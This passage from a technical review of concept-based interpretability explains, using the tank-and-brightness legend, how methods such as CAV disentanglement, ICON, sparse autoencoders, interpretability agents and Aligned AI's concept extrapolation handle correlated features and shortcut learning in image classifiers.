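Some of the same researchers took up that problem a few years later. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, worked with CelebA, where beards and neckties both appear almost only on men. The CAVs for the two concepts pointed in similar directions. Their repair trains all the CAVs together and minimises

L = L_CAV + α · L_orth

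L_CAV measures how badly each CAV fits its own labels. L_orth sums the squared similarities between every pair of different CAVs, so it is zero when all the CAVs are at right angles. α sets the balance between the two aims. If it is too small, the CAVs stay entangled, and if it is too large, they end up at right angles but no longer match their concepts. Values between 0.0001 and 1 worked well for CelebA. Users can also put a heavier penalty on pairs they especially want to separate.

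In two networks and two image collections, the CAVs became nearly perpendicular to each other within 300 rounds of training. To check whether each CAV still matched its concept, Erogullari and colleagues ranked pictures along it and measured how often a picture with the concept came above one without it. That rate changed little on average, but "pale skin" became easier to recognise and "young" became harder.

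This check can mislead because, as *Probing the Probes* shows, a CAV can rank pictures well by using the wrong features. Experiments that use the CAV to edit pictures are more convincing. Erogullari and colleagues used a program that turns a portrait into a list of numbers and back. When they moved the numbers along the original CAV for "necktie", the program added a tie, but also a moustache and glasses. When they used the corrected CAV, the program added the tie and changed the face much less.

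They also added a timestamp to 40% of the portraits of blonde people and 0.5% of the others, to create a shortcut. They added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and 10% of those without. They then tried to remove the network's reliance on the timestamp by subtracting the timestamp's CAV from the activations. With the original CAV, the network improved slightly on pictures with timestamps but became much less accurate on clean ones, because the subtraction removed other information too. With the corrected CAV, it did well on both.

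The army could try this repair on an incomplete correlation. At r = 0.9, the difference of averages puts the "tank" arrow 42 degrees from the tank axis and the "bright" arrow 48 degrees from the same axis, so the arrows are 6 degrees apart. If the repair turns both by the same amount until they form a right angle, each lands exactly on its own axis. The result is exact because the example puts the tank and brightness axes at right angles. If the network's true directions were 60 degrees apart, forcing the arrows to 90 would leave each of them 15 degrees off. Nicolson and colleagues give "blue" and "sky" as an example of concepts that are linked by nature and that nobody should treat as independent.

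At r = 1, "tank" and "bright" have identical labels. The repair can still produce two arrows at right angles, but swapping them leaves L unchanged, so it can't reliably match each arrow to its concept. One run might put the "tank" arrow near the tank axis, and the next might put it near the brightness axis.

### Changing the picture instead

An auditor can avoid the geometry altogether by changing a concept in the picture and watching the prediction. Goyal and colleagues define the Causal Concept Effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

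CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, f(I) is the classifier's output, and E is the average over images. do(C = 1) means adding the concept to a picture without changing anything else, which differs from selecting pictures that already have it. If cars and bicycles often appear together, pictures with cars will get higher bicycle scores than pictures without them, whether or not the classifier uses cars. Editing the cars out and checking whether the bicycle scores change shows if it does. Swapping the colours in the bar experiment was this kind of intervention, and the effect of colour was zero.

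The next table applies the definition to four possible detectors, each of which would classify all the army's photographs correctly. The averages assume equal numbers of tank and forest photographs.

| What the detector needs in order to answer "tank" | Effect of brightness | Effect of a tank | Answer for a tank at dusk | Answer for a sunny, empty wood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 0 | No tank | Tank |
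| A tank | 0 | 1 | Tank | No tank |
| Both together | 0.5 | 0.5 | No tank | No tank |
| Either one | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tank | Tank |

The auditor can identify the first two detectors immediately from the effects, but can't tell the last two apart. Those two fail in opposite ways, but averaging over all the photographs hides how the two concepts combine. To distinguish them, the auditor would have to look at the detectors' outputs for each kind of edited picture separately.

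Goyal and colleagues give "brightness above some threshold" as an example of a concept, and brightness is easy to change. Multiplying every pixel value by 0.4 makes a sunny photograph gloomy but leaves its shadows crisp, so a detector that relied on shadows would still classify it as a tank. The auditor can also darken only the sky, or soften only the shadows, to test the legend's rival explanations one at a time.

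Tanks are harder to change. Pasting one into a forest photograph is fairly simple, though the edges may show and the tank has to match the light. Removing one requires a generative model, a program that produces new pictures, to invent the trees behind it. Goyal and colleagues used a conditional variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from that code and labels for the concept and the class. To change the concept, they kept the code and changed the concept label before rebuilding the picture.

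They trained this model on the same pictures as the classifier and warn that it can pick up the same correlations, for instance by adding cars whenever someone asks for bicycles. The army's photographs include no sunny woods without tanks, so a model trained on them might well produce a dark wood when asked to remove the tank. The brightness detector's output would then change to "no tank", and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it had been detecting the tank. A generative model trained on a much wider range of photographs would have learned from sunny woods without tanks. The auditor would still have to compare the brightness of each picture before and after the edit, which is easy to measure.

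### Dividing up the variance

Editing pictures is impractical for concepts such as a patient's income or the scanner's settings. *ICON decomposition* (August 2026) handles these by analysing many labelled concepts at once. Its method, ICON, estimates how much of a layer's variance (how much the activations differ from picture to picture) belongs to each concept.

The user supplies a set of audit images and a table that labels each image for every concept, with the outcome, here "tank" or "no tank", as an extra column. ICON then applies a standard technique called partial least squares. It finds a weighted mixture of the label columns and a weighted mixture of the activations that vary together as strongly as possible, subtracts this pair from the data, and repeats until a new pair would add less than 1% of the total association.

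ICON next divides each mixture among the original concepts, starting with the one with the largest weight. That concept gets all the variance it can explain, and each later concept gets only what it explains beyond the earlier ones. The shares of all the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained remainder add up to 100%, so users can compare them between layers.

To see why the order matters, suppose an activation follows brightness exactly and the only columns are brightness and tanks. The table compares ICON with two older measures of importance.

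| Method | Brightness, tank at r = 0.9 | Brightness, tank at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept on its own (marginal R²) | 100%, 81% | 100%, 100% |
| What each adds to the other (partial R²) | 19%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Strongest concept first (ICON) | 100%, 0% | 100% to one of them, 0% to the other |

At r = 0.9, only ICON gives the right answer. Measuring each concept on its own attributes some of the variance due to brightness to tanks, and counting only what each concept adds beyond the other leaves out most of the variance due to brightness. At r = 1, the two columns are identical, so ICON has no basis for putting one before the other.

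The researchers tested ICON on simulated pictures of coloured shapes, for which they could work out each concept's true importance. Only 15 of the 100 concepts could influence the networks. They trained 90 networks and gave every method the same 500 pictures and 30 concepts. Their error measure runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (completely wrong). At the last hidden layer, ICON's error was 0.22, against 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the layer before, it was 0.34 against 0.52. At the final score, partial R² did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

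ICON gained most of its advantage by ignoring irrelevant concepts that were correlated with relevant ones. As that correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe gave the irrelevant concepts 8 to 12 times as much importance, while ICON's figure hardly changed. (The comparison is a little unfair to probes and CAVs, whose scores were never meant to be shares of variance.)

A second experiment used photographs of skin lesions and a network trained only on pictures without a microscope lens. The researchers added a lens to some of the melanoma pictures in the audit set, raising the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. A correct method should give the lens no importance in the last two layers. ICON gave it less than 1% throughout. The probe's figure rose with the correlation to 12%, and the scores from both kinds of CAV stayed high. Pattern-based CAVs were meant to reduce such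 errors, but Pahde and other researchers report that they did not.

ICON also detected a lens that networks had learned to use. The researchers trained ten networks, adding the lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures, and ICON's figure for the lens at the final scores rose from about 0% to 43%. But in the audit images for this test, the correlation between lens and melanoma was only 0.30. At high correlations, the researchers tested only whether ICON would recognize that a network was not using a concept. A rule that gives all the shared variance to the strongest concept makes that easier, but it could also make ICON miss a concept that the network does use.

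The researchers also tested ICON on brain scans, where they had planted no shortcuts. One network trained to recognise binge drinkers was right 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. ICON attributed the largest share of the final score to the person's sex and almost nothing further to binge drinking itself. When the researchers retrained the network on a group in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, which supports this attribution.

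A second network estimated people's age. A probe ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, presumably because older people are more often retired. ICON gave employment status no importance, and a separate statistical test found no significant dependence on it after controlling for age and the other leading concepts. The test did find small dependencies on three concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age.

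ICON needs labels for every concept, and it can't discover one the user has left out. The share of variance it leaves unexplained is meant to warn of missing concepts, but that share also grows when the network encodes a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't capture. In the skin experiment, about 80% or more of the variance in every hidden layer was unexplained. *ICON decomposition* recommends checking ICON's findings with further tests, such as pictures in which the suspected correlation is absent.

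On the army's own photographs, ICON could easily report that brightness had no effect on the detector when it did. Suppose an auditor labels each photograph "bright" or "dark" by eye and gets 5% of them wrong. The detector classifies every photograph correctly, so its outputs match the outcome perfectly and the brightness labels slightly less well. ICON would put the outcome first, attribute all the variance in the outputs to it, and report 0% for brightness. The result would look just as reassuring if the auditor hadn't thought of brightness at all, because the outcome would still account for all the variance.

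## Do newer automatic discovery methods separate correlated features?

An auditor who hasn't thought of brightness needs a method, such as ACE, that finds concepts without labels. But ACE can't group a piece of sunlit hull under both "tank" and "bright". Most later discovery methods can, because they describe each piece as a mixture of concepts.

### From clusters to mixtures

Suppose an auditor cuts photographs into patches and writes each patch's activations as one row of a table A. The newer methods look for two tables whose product comes close to A:

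A ≈ UW

Each row of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how strongly the concepts are present in one patch. If a patch has strengths of 0.8 and 0.3 for two concepts, the method rebuilds its activations as 0.8 times the first direction plus 0.3 times the second. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, point out that ACE fits this scheme too, along with its successors ICE, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, and CRAFT. The methods differ in what they allow in the two tables:

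| Method | Strengths (U) | Directions (W) |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | A single 1 in each row, otherwise 0 | Cluster centres |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Any numbers, uncorrelated across patches | At right angles to each other |
| Non-negative factorisation (ICE, CRAFT) | Zero or positive | Zero or positive |
| Sparse autoencoder | Zero or positive, and mostly zero | Usually more directions than activations |

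In the earlier example, the piece of hull is at (1, 1) and the piece of sky is at (0, 1), where the first number stands for tanks and the second for brightness. The brightness they share doesn't affect how k-means clusters them, but non-negative factorisation has to reconstruct both numbers, so it must account for that brightness. One exact solution uses the directions (1, 0) for "tank" and (0, 1) for "bright". The sky is then one unit of "bright" and the hull is one unit of each, a separation ACE can't produce.

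The directions (1, 1) and (0, 1) also rebuild both pieces exactly, as does (1, t) paired with (0, 1) for any t between 0 and 1. The sky fixes the brightness direction, because no mixture of other non-negative directions adds up to (0, 1). A tank at dusk would fix the tank direction in the same way, but the army has no photograph of one. If the method returns (1, 1) and the auditor names it "tank hull", the brightness detector's score rises along that direction and the hull is again wrongly credited, though "bright" would now also be on the list.

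Patches matter here. Whole photographs from both classes are either (1, 1) or (0, 0), and a single direction, (1, 1), rebuilds them all.

PCA would do worse than non-negative factorisation on the tank photographs. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) note that PCA can't represent a concept that doesn't affect the variance. If every patch is equally bright, PCA removes brightness when it starts by subtracting the average row. They consider non-negative factorisation's lack of such a constant term a weakness, but for the tank detector it would be an advantage.

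### When can a method recover the true directions?

In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) treat the choice between rival solutions as a mathematical question. They assume that a few underlying components, such as shape and colour, generate each image, and that the network's activations are a linear mixture of them. The components are identifiable if a discovery method provably recovers each one, apart from their order and scale.

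PCA can recover the true components if they are uncorrelated, have different variances, and lie at right angles in activation space. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose outputs are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one output gives no information about the others. It works for directions at any angle, but only if the true components are independent and at most one of them follows a bell curve.

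Both methods fail on correlated features because the true features don't meet the criterion the methods use to choose directions. Suppose tanks and brightness have equal variance and a correlation of r. For any r between 0 and 1, PCA returns the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which represent "tank plus brightness" and "tank minus brightness". Neither direction isolates tanks or brightness. At r = 0.9, the first direction accounts for 95% of the variance, so an auditor who looked only at the largest component would see one feature.

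Leemann and colleagues instead propose disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA), which looks for directions in activation space that respond to separate groups of pixels. It assumes that each component changes a different part of the image, as a bird's wings and head do. Their proof places no limit on how strongly the components are correlated, but it requires a network that encodes all of them and nothing else. A detector trained on the army's photographs might not meet this requirement, because it might not encode tanks at all.

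Brightness also violates the assumption about pixels, since more light changes the tank's pixels too. A second method, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), lets two components change the same pixels as long as their patterns of change are at right angles. Suppose extra light raises every pixel by the same amount. Adding a tank changes only the pixels it covers, each by the difference between the tank and the trees behind it. The two patterns are at right angles only if those differences add up to zero, which means the tank must be exactly as bright, on average, as the trees it hides, and this might be nearly true of a well-camouflaged tank.

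IMA also requires that the relative sizes of the components' effects differ between at least two images. Otherwise a method could divide the sky into left and right or into upper and lower, with no basis for choosing between the two.

Each method perfectly recovered the components of artificial images built to satisfy its own assumptions and violate the other method's. Leemann and colleagues then used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of a geometric shape in a room. They correlated two of the six properties, such as the colours of the floor and the background, and trained four kinds of encoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, one encoder scored 0.50 before any correction, 0.26 with PCA, 0.57 with ICA, 0.62 with IMA and 0.64 with DMA. DMA or IMA did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of encoder and correlated pair.

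They also tested an image classifier, which is closer to the tank case:

| Method | No added correlation | Strong correlation | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| ICA | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| IMA | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| DMA | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

ICA is clearly the best choice for independent features, but its score halves when two of them are correlated. DMA's score holds steady but is mediocre throughout. Leemann and colleagues suggest that ICA and DMA improve at the strongest correlation because the two correlated components start to behave as one, which makes the task easier. For the army, treating tanks and brightness as one component would be the mistake to avoid. In another experiment, the new methods' advantage disappeared above a correlation of about 0.85, possibly because the encoder itself had merged the two components.

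### Candles that turned out to be darkness

The same paper contains a real example of a network that uses darkness. ResNet50 mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. To explain the error, Leemann and colleagues treated single neurons near the end of the network as concepts and used an earlier method of theirs to describe them in words. The most active neuron was described as "candles, burning, flame, fire, fires".

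Leemann and colleagues found that the neuron responds to very dark images, though a reader would naturally conclude that the network had mistaken the glow of the traffic light for a candle. Most jack-o'-lantern pictures have a dark background, and most candle pictures presumably do too, which would explain the neuron's name. In the simplified version of the example that opens their paper, they call the concept "darkness".

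The neuron's activation was 1.92. Its weight was 0.24 for "jack-o'-lantern" and 0.15 for "traffic light", so it added 0.46 to one score and 0.29 to the other. Of the three concepts listed for each class, it contributed the most to the wrong answer. The arithmetic was correct, but because the neuron was misnamed, a user who trusted the name might have tried to repair the network by adding pictures of traffic lights without any glow.

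This example shows that a neuron in an ordinary network can respond mostly to darkness, and that an automatic description of the neuron can still miss this. It doesn't show that DMA or any other discovery method can find darkness, because the concept was a neuron already in the network. Leemann and colleagues also don't report brightening the photograph to see whether the answer changed.

### What a sparsity penalty rewards

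Sparse autoencoders are the most popular of the newer methods. They are small networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a few active concepts. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained one on the activations of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. From a list of activations a, the autoencoder computes a list of strengths u, sets any negative strengths to zero, and uses the rest to build an approximation â. Training minimises

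L = ‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in u)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight.

CLIP places words and pictures in the same space, so Rao and colleagues could name each concept automatically by finding the nearest of 20,000 common English words. The concepts included "turquoise", "fog" and "silhouette", which ACE would struggle to cut out of a photograph. They trained their autoencoder on a large, general collection of images. An auditor could train an autoencoder this way so that it learns "dark" from pictures unrelated to tanks, provided the tank detector's activations still distinguish darkness from the absence of tanks.

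On the army's own photographs, the penalty works against separation. Every tank photograph has the activations (1, 1) and every forest photograph has (0, 0). Concept directions usually have length one, since otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty with long directions and tiny strengths. There are at least two ways to rebuild the tank photographs perfectly:

| Directions | Strengths for a tank photograph | Penalty |
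|---|---|---|
| "Tank" (1, 0) and "bright" (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One merged direction, (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The merged direction has the lower loss for any positive λ, even if the network keeps tanks and brightness on separate activations.

A few photographs of dark tanks and sunny woods would help, because the merged direction can't rebuild (1, 0) or (0, 1). An autoencoder with room for only two directions would then need separate ones for "tank" and "bright". With room for a third, it could lower the penalty by adding "sunlit tank" for the photographs that show both. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites an earlier warning that an autoencoder may learn a "red triangle" feature in addition to "red" and "triangle".

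### Too few concepts to go round

Chanin and colleagues study a different cause of merging, which is that an autoencoder has fewer concept directions than the network has features. They trained single-direction autoencoders on artificial activations made from two features. When the features were independent, the direction matched the more common one. When they were correlated, it usually also included part of the other. They call this feature hedging. It happens because rebuilding both features badly gives a lower squared error than rebuilding one perfectly and ignoring the other.

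In one of their set-ups, the second feature occurs only together with the first, as tanks occur only in bright photographs. Let p be the share of photographs that are bright but empty, and q the share that show a sunlit tank. If the reconstruction error alone decides, the best single direction tilts away from brightness and towards tanks by an angle θ, where

tan 2θ = 2q/p

Chanin and colleagues used p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, which gives 17 degrees, and then swapped the two values, which gives 40 degrees. As empty bright photographs become rarer, the angle approaches 45 degrees, the complete mixture that the sparsity penalty also rewards. Adding a penalty did not change the best direction for either pair of values. When the second feature could also occur alone and the correlation was weak, a strong enough penalty prevented the merging. An autoencoder with a direction for each feature learned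 both correctly despite the correlation.

An auditor might use a very wide autoencoder to reduce the mixing of correlated features, but Chanin and colleagues found some mixing at every width they tested on a language model, from 128 to 65,536. They added 64 directions to each trained autoencoder and measured how the old ones changed. If an old direction lost part of a new one, it had probably absorbed that feature before. Wider autoencoders showed much less of this mixing.

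The constant term can also hide a feature. In the test with independent features, the autoencoder's constant learned the direction of the feature that had no concept of its own. An auditor who trained an autoencoder only on the tank photographs could miss brightness this way, because brightness is always present and people inspect the concepts rather than the constant.

Besides width, the number of concepts an autoencoder can use at a time also matters. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines autoencoders limited to too few. In a small model with five features, the paper reports no mixing when the features were uncorrelated, and more mixing as the correlation grew stronger, whether positive or negative. When the correlation was negative, the autoencoder subtracted part of one feature from the other. "Dark" and "tank" are negatively correlated in the army's photographs, so a "dark" concept could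 come out as "dark and no tank".

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without learning the right concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) finds that stronger correlations between features let autoencoders explain more of the variance but slightly reduce how well their concepts detect the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three common designs explained about 70% of the variance in artificial activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 underlying features. A fourth design recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test.

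Training may also miss the solution with the lowest loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on data in which some features occur only together with others. In the two-feature case, the exact minimum merges such features. None of the runs merged them or recovered the full set. The learned directions typically had a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature, where 0.95 counted as recovery, and far too many were active at once. The calculation with 2λ and 1.41λ therefore shows which solution has the lower loss, but a real autoencoder could still return a different and equally unhelpful one.

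### Tests on pictures

Most of this evidence comes from artificial activations and language models. For images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes earlier tests that used collages of separate objects, and a set of bird pictures with swapped features, which was suited to a different kind of model. It concludes that the field still lacked a test using complex images with known answers.

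The Waterbirds dataset, in which birds are pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match their type, is a partial substitute. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that switching off autoencoder concepts removed the influence of the background better than switching off parts of CLIP itself. This result is encouraging but limited, because a bird and its background occupy different pixels and CLIP has seen many birds in other places. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) dropped a Waterbirds test because the three image models it examined didn't seem to pick up the correlation.

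*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) finds shortcuts in an ordinary ImageNet model without anyone inspecting the concepts. It traces connections between features inside the model and flags features that strongly support a class but rarely appear with it. It found, for example, graffiti for freight cars and feeders for hummingbirds. The test would miss brightness in the army's photographs because brightness appears with every tank. The auditor would need photographs from a less biased source to learn that tanks often appear without sunshine.

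### Agents that edit the picture

A discovered direction still has to be named and tested, and a language model can do both. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that investigates parts of image networks. It starts with the pictures that activate a neuron most, suggests what they have in common, generates or edits pictures to test the idea, and revises its description based on the results. For the "candles" neuron, it could compare the response to a dark street without candles with the response to a candle in a bright room. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a MAIA agent to label the concepts of a sparse autoencoder, with up to 25 rounds of experiments per concept.

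MAIA's designers ran it on a classifier trained on Spawrious, a set of dog pictures in which researchers had deliberately linked breeds to backgrounds. The agent picked out neurons that recognised a breed regardless of its surroundings, and a new classifier built on those neurons did better on the test pictures than one built on all the neurons. The agent was asked only to find the reliable neurons, not to name an unknown shortcut.

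In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave that task to a successor called SAIA. After SAIA reaches a conclusion, it generates one set of pictures that should score highly and one that should not. If the scores don't separate as expected, it starts another round. Li and colleagues tested it on 130 models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that scores birds lower unless they are on a beach. A language model compared each method's descriptions with the right answers. When the dependency was strong, it rated SAIA's above those of simpler methods about 60% of the time. SAIA ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, so a current model would probably do better.

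Another ten models each depended on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five that required just one of the two. Li and colleagues think SAIA stops searching once it has found one attribute. A detector that labelled a picture "tank" if it either contained a tank or was bright would pose the same problem.

None of the 130 models was like the army's detector, though. Li and colleagues built them by combining an object detector with an attribute detector, so each one gives a low score if the object is missing. SAIA's final check compares pictures of the object with and without the attribute. On the tank detector, it would compare sunlit tanks with tanks at dusk and could correctly report a reliance on brightness. But the check includes no pictures of sunny, empty woods, so it couldn't distinguish a detector that needs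 both a tank and brightness from one that ignores tanks.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) presents the most direct test on planted shortcuts. Alavi pasted birds onto matching backgrounds in 95% of pictures and added a watermark that agreed with the label in 90%. The method, MD-PEEL, collects pictures that the network classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and compares their captions with those of confidently classified pictures. A language model turns the differences into hypotheses, which MD-PEEL tests by editing the pictures. MD-PEEL named both the background and the watermark. On a harder collection of dog pictures, its answers, such as "lush, tropical background", did not match the keywords Alavi had fixed in advance.

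MD-PEEL can also work from low-confidence cases alone, the only kind the army's photographs would supply. The tank detector's confidence is probably lowest for the dimmest tanks and highest for the brightest, so captions that mention "overcast" and "sunny" might be enough to suggest the weather. Nobody has published such a test. In the closest experiment, Alavi planted a colour tint over whole pictures of cats and dogs, along with a border, a corner patch and a faint pattern. A simpler version of the method found all four in every run, but Alavi had supplied the list of candidates and the exact edits.

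In a version with eight planted shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the network's answer, because the others together had more influence. A test that counted changed answers found none of the shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured the change in the score found all eight. Sky, shadows and total light could mask one another's effects in the same way, so an agent that darkens only the sky should check the tank score as well as the answer.

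When MD-PEEL had to generate edits, they were its weak point. Only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed its automatic check had actually changed the background. Its editor selects a region and repaints it, which suits editing a watermark better than changing the lighting. The agent would do better to change brightness without the editor, since darkening a whole photograph takes one line of code.

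## Can training on ambiguous labels recover both brightness and tanks?

Leask and colleagues built the tank detector of the legend. They collected photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, then fine-tuned (further trained) a CLIP vision transformer to label them "tank" or "no tank". It learned to classify the photographs by brightness, but a second classifier they then trained on the same labels relied on the tanks.

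Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation is also abbreviated ACE, but it trains new classifiers that fit the labels in different ways, whereas the automatic concept-based explanations method searches a finished classifier for concepts. An auditor using Aligned AI's method can therefore learn about an existing classifier only by comparing it with a new one.

### A detector built to fail

Leask and colleagues showed 30 training photographs in order of the first classifier's certainty, with all the tanks on one side and all the forests on the other. They then collected similar photographs in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked, and left these unlabelled. In a random 30 of them, the order no longer separated tanks from forests, and the "tank" side held more pictures without a tank than with one.

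The algorithm used the unlabelled photographs to find a second classifier that fitted the original labels. To see how the two classifiers differed, Leask and colleagues looked for the photographs on which they disagreed most. They chose one that the old classifier labelled a tank and the new one a forest, presumably a bright forest, and one with the labels reversed, presumably a dark tank. The new classifier also sorted the unlabelled photographs correctly.

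The post doesn't give error rates or the number of photographs, so the published evidence is a few rows of pictures. It also doesn't explain the method, and a reader who asked for technical details was promised a paper. Leask and colleagues don't report darkening a tank photograph to check that the first classifier relied on brightness rather than blue sky or crisp shadows.

*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) describes the result as separating "darkness" from "tankiness", but it puts the tanks in cloudy weather, the reverse of the original post. Versions of the tank legend also differ on the weather.

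### Two heads that must disagree somewhere

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, explain how Aligned AI's ACE works. They tested it on images other than the tank photographs, so the version that built the second tank classifier may have differed in its details.

The network has a shared body and two separate final layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises

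L = L_labelled + λ · L_unlabelled

The first term is the ordinary training loss for both heads, so each head has to classify the army's photographs correctly. The second term makes the heads disagree on some of the unlabelled photographs, and λ sets its weight.

For an unlabelled photograph, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that heads 1 and 2 give to "tank". The product p₁(1 − p₂) is high when head 1 favours "tank" and head 2 favours "forest", and (1 − p₁)p₂ is high in the opposite case. The algorithm finds the k photographs with the highest values of the first product, which form set A, and the k with the highest values of the second, which form set B. Then

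L_unlabelled = −(1/k) Σ_A [log p₁ + log(1 − p₂)] − (1/k) Σ_B [log(1 − p₁) + log p₂]

This loss falls as the heads become more confident in their opposite answers on sets A and B. The remaining photographs don't affect it. The algorithm chooses the sets again at every training step.

Suppose both heads start by relying on brightness but differ slightly by chance. For one dark tank, head 1 gives a probability of 0.3 and head 2 gives 0.4. The product for set B is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the product for set A is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If 0.28 is among the highest values for set B, the photograph joins that set, and training lowers head 1's probability and raises head 2's.

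To achieve this, head 2 needs to use a property that the dark tank shares with the army's tanks but not with its forests, and the most obvious one is the presence of a tank. Outputting "tank" for every dark picture wouldn't work, because the army's dark forests are labeled "no tank".

The user sets k by supplying a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled photographs on which the two rules give different answers. With 100 unlabelled photographs and a bound of 0.1, the algorithm normally puts five in each set. The bound starts at zero and rises during training, so at first the loss applies only to the photographs on which the heads already differ most.

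### How many disagreements?

Two research groups published similar methods in 2022. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced DivDis, which also trains several heads on a shared network. DivDis minimises the mutual information between the heads' answers on unlabelled pictures, a quantity that is zero when the answers are statistically independent.

Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every picture while relying on the same feature. They also added an optional term that keeps each head's share of "tank" predictions close to a value the user sets. This prevents a head from predicting the same label for every unlabelled picture.

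Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which trains separate models one after another. The first is an ordinary classifier. The second has to fit the labels while keeping the following quantity low, on average, over all the unlabelled pictures:

−log[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the two models disagree if each samples its answer from its own probabilities. The loss is therefore zero only if the models disagree with complete confidence on every picture.

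Suppose the army has 100 unlabelled photographs, of which 45 show bright tanks, 45 dark forests, five dark tanks and five bright forests. A perfect brightness classifier and a perfect tank classifier would disagree on the last ten. DivDis favours 50 disagreements and D-BAT favours 100, so both methods penalise the correct pair of classifiers. Aligned AI's ACE, with a bound of 0.1, gives the same pair a loss of zero on the unlabelled photographs.

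Daniels and colleagues prove the general version for two features. The correct pair always achieves the lowest possible loss under Aligned AI's ACE if the bounds aren't set too high. Under DivDis, it does so only if the features are independent in the unlabelled data, and under D-BAT, only if they always disagree. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the correct pair, and other pairs may achieve the same loss.

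### Faces, birds and coloured digits

Low mix rates are the hard case, and Aligned AI designed the HappyFaces test for them. According to Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, every smiling face in the labelled pictures has "HAPPY" written across it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The unlabelled pictures also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". The algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word.

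Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% over mix rates from 0% to 30%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because two copies of a perfect word classifier would score 75% by always getting the word right and getting the expression right half the time.

Daniels and colleagues used six datasets in which two features were completely correlated in the labelled data. One consisted of points on a grid, and two joined a handwritten digit to a picture of clothing or a vehicle. The other three paired birds with backgrounds, hair colour with gender, and negation words with contradictions between sentences. They trained each method at mix rates from 10% to 100% and measured how well its two heads recovered the two features.

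With a bound of 0.1, Aligned AI's ACE did best at a mix rate of 10%, and its scores fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of 50% and above, and poorly below that. DivDis did best at 50% and D-BAT at 100%, which is consistent with the calculation with 100 photographs.

They also ran the methods on the original Waterbirds pictures, where bird and background are imperfectly correlated. The table shows percentage accuracy when the methods received only the bird labels. The last column gives accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background was hardest.

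| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, hardest combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| Aligned AI's ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| Aligned AI's ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

Aligned AI's ACE is hardly better than DivDis at recognising birds, and the difference is within the variation between runs. It is much better at recognising backgrounds if the bound is 0.5. This matters for an audit because the background classifier isolates the shortcut. Daniels and colleagues used the correct test answers to decide which head counted as the bird classifier, so these scores apply only if someone has already chosen the right head. Aligned AI partly funded the research and has a patent pending on the method.

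DivDis and D-BAT also did well in their designers' own tests. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background are completely correlated in the training data. They report 82.4% accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two classifiers trained normally.

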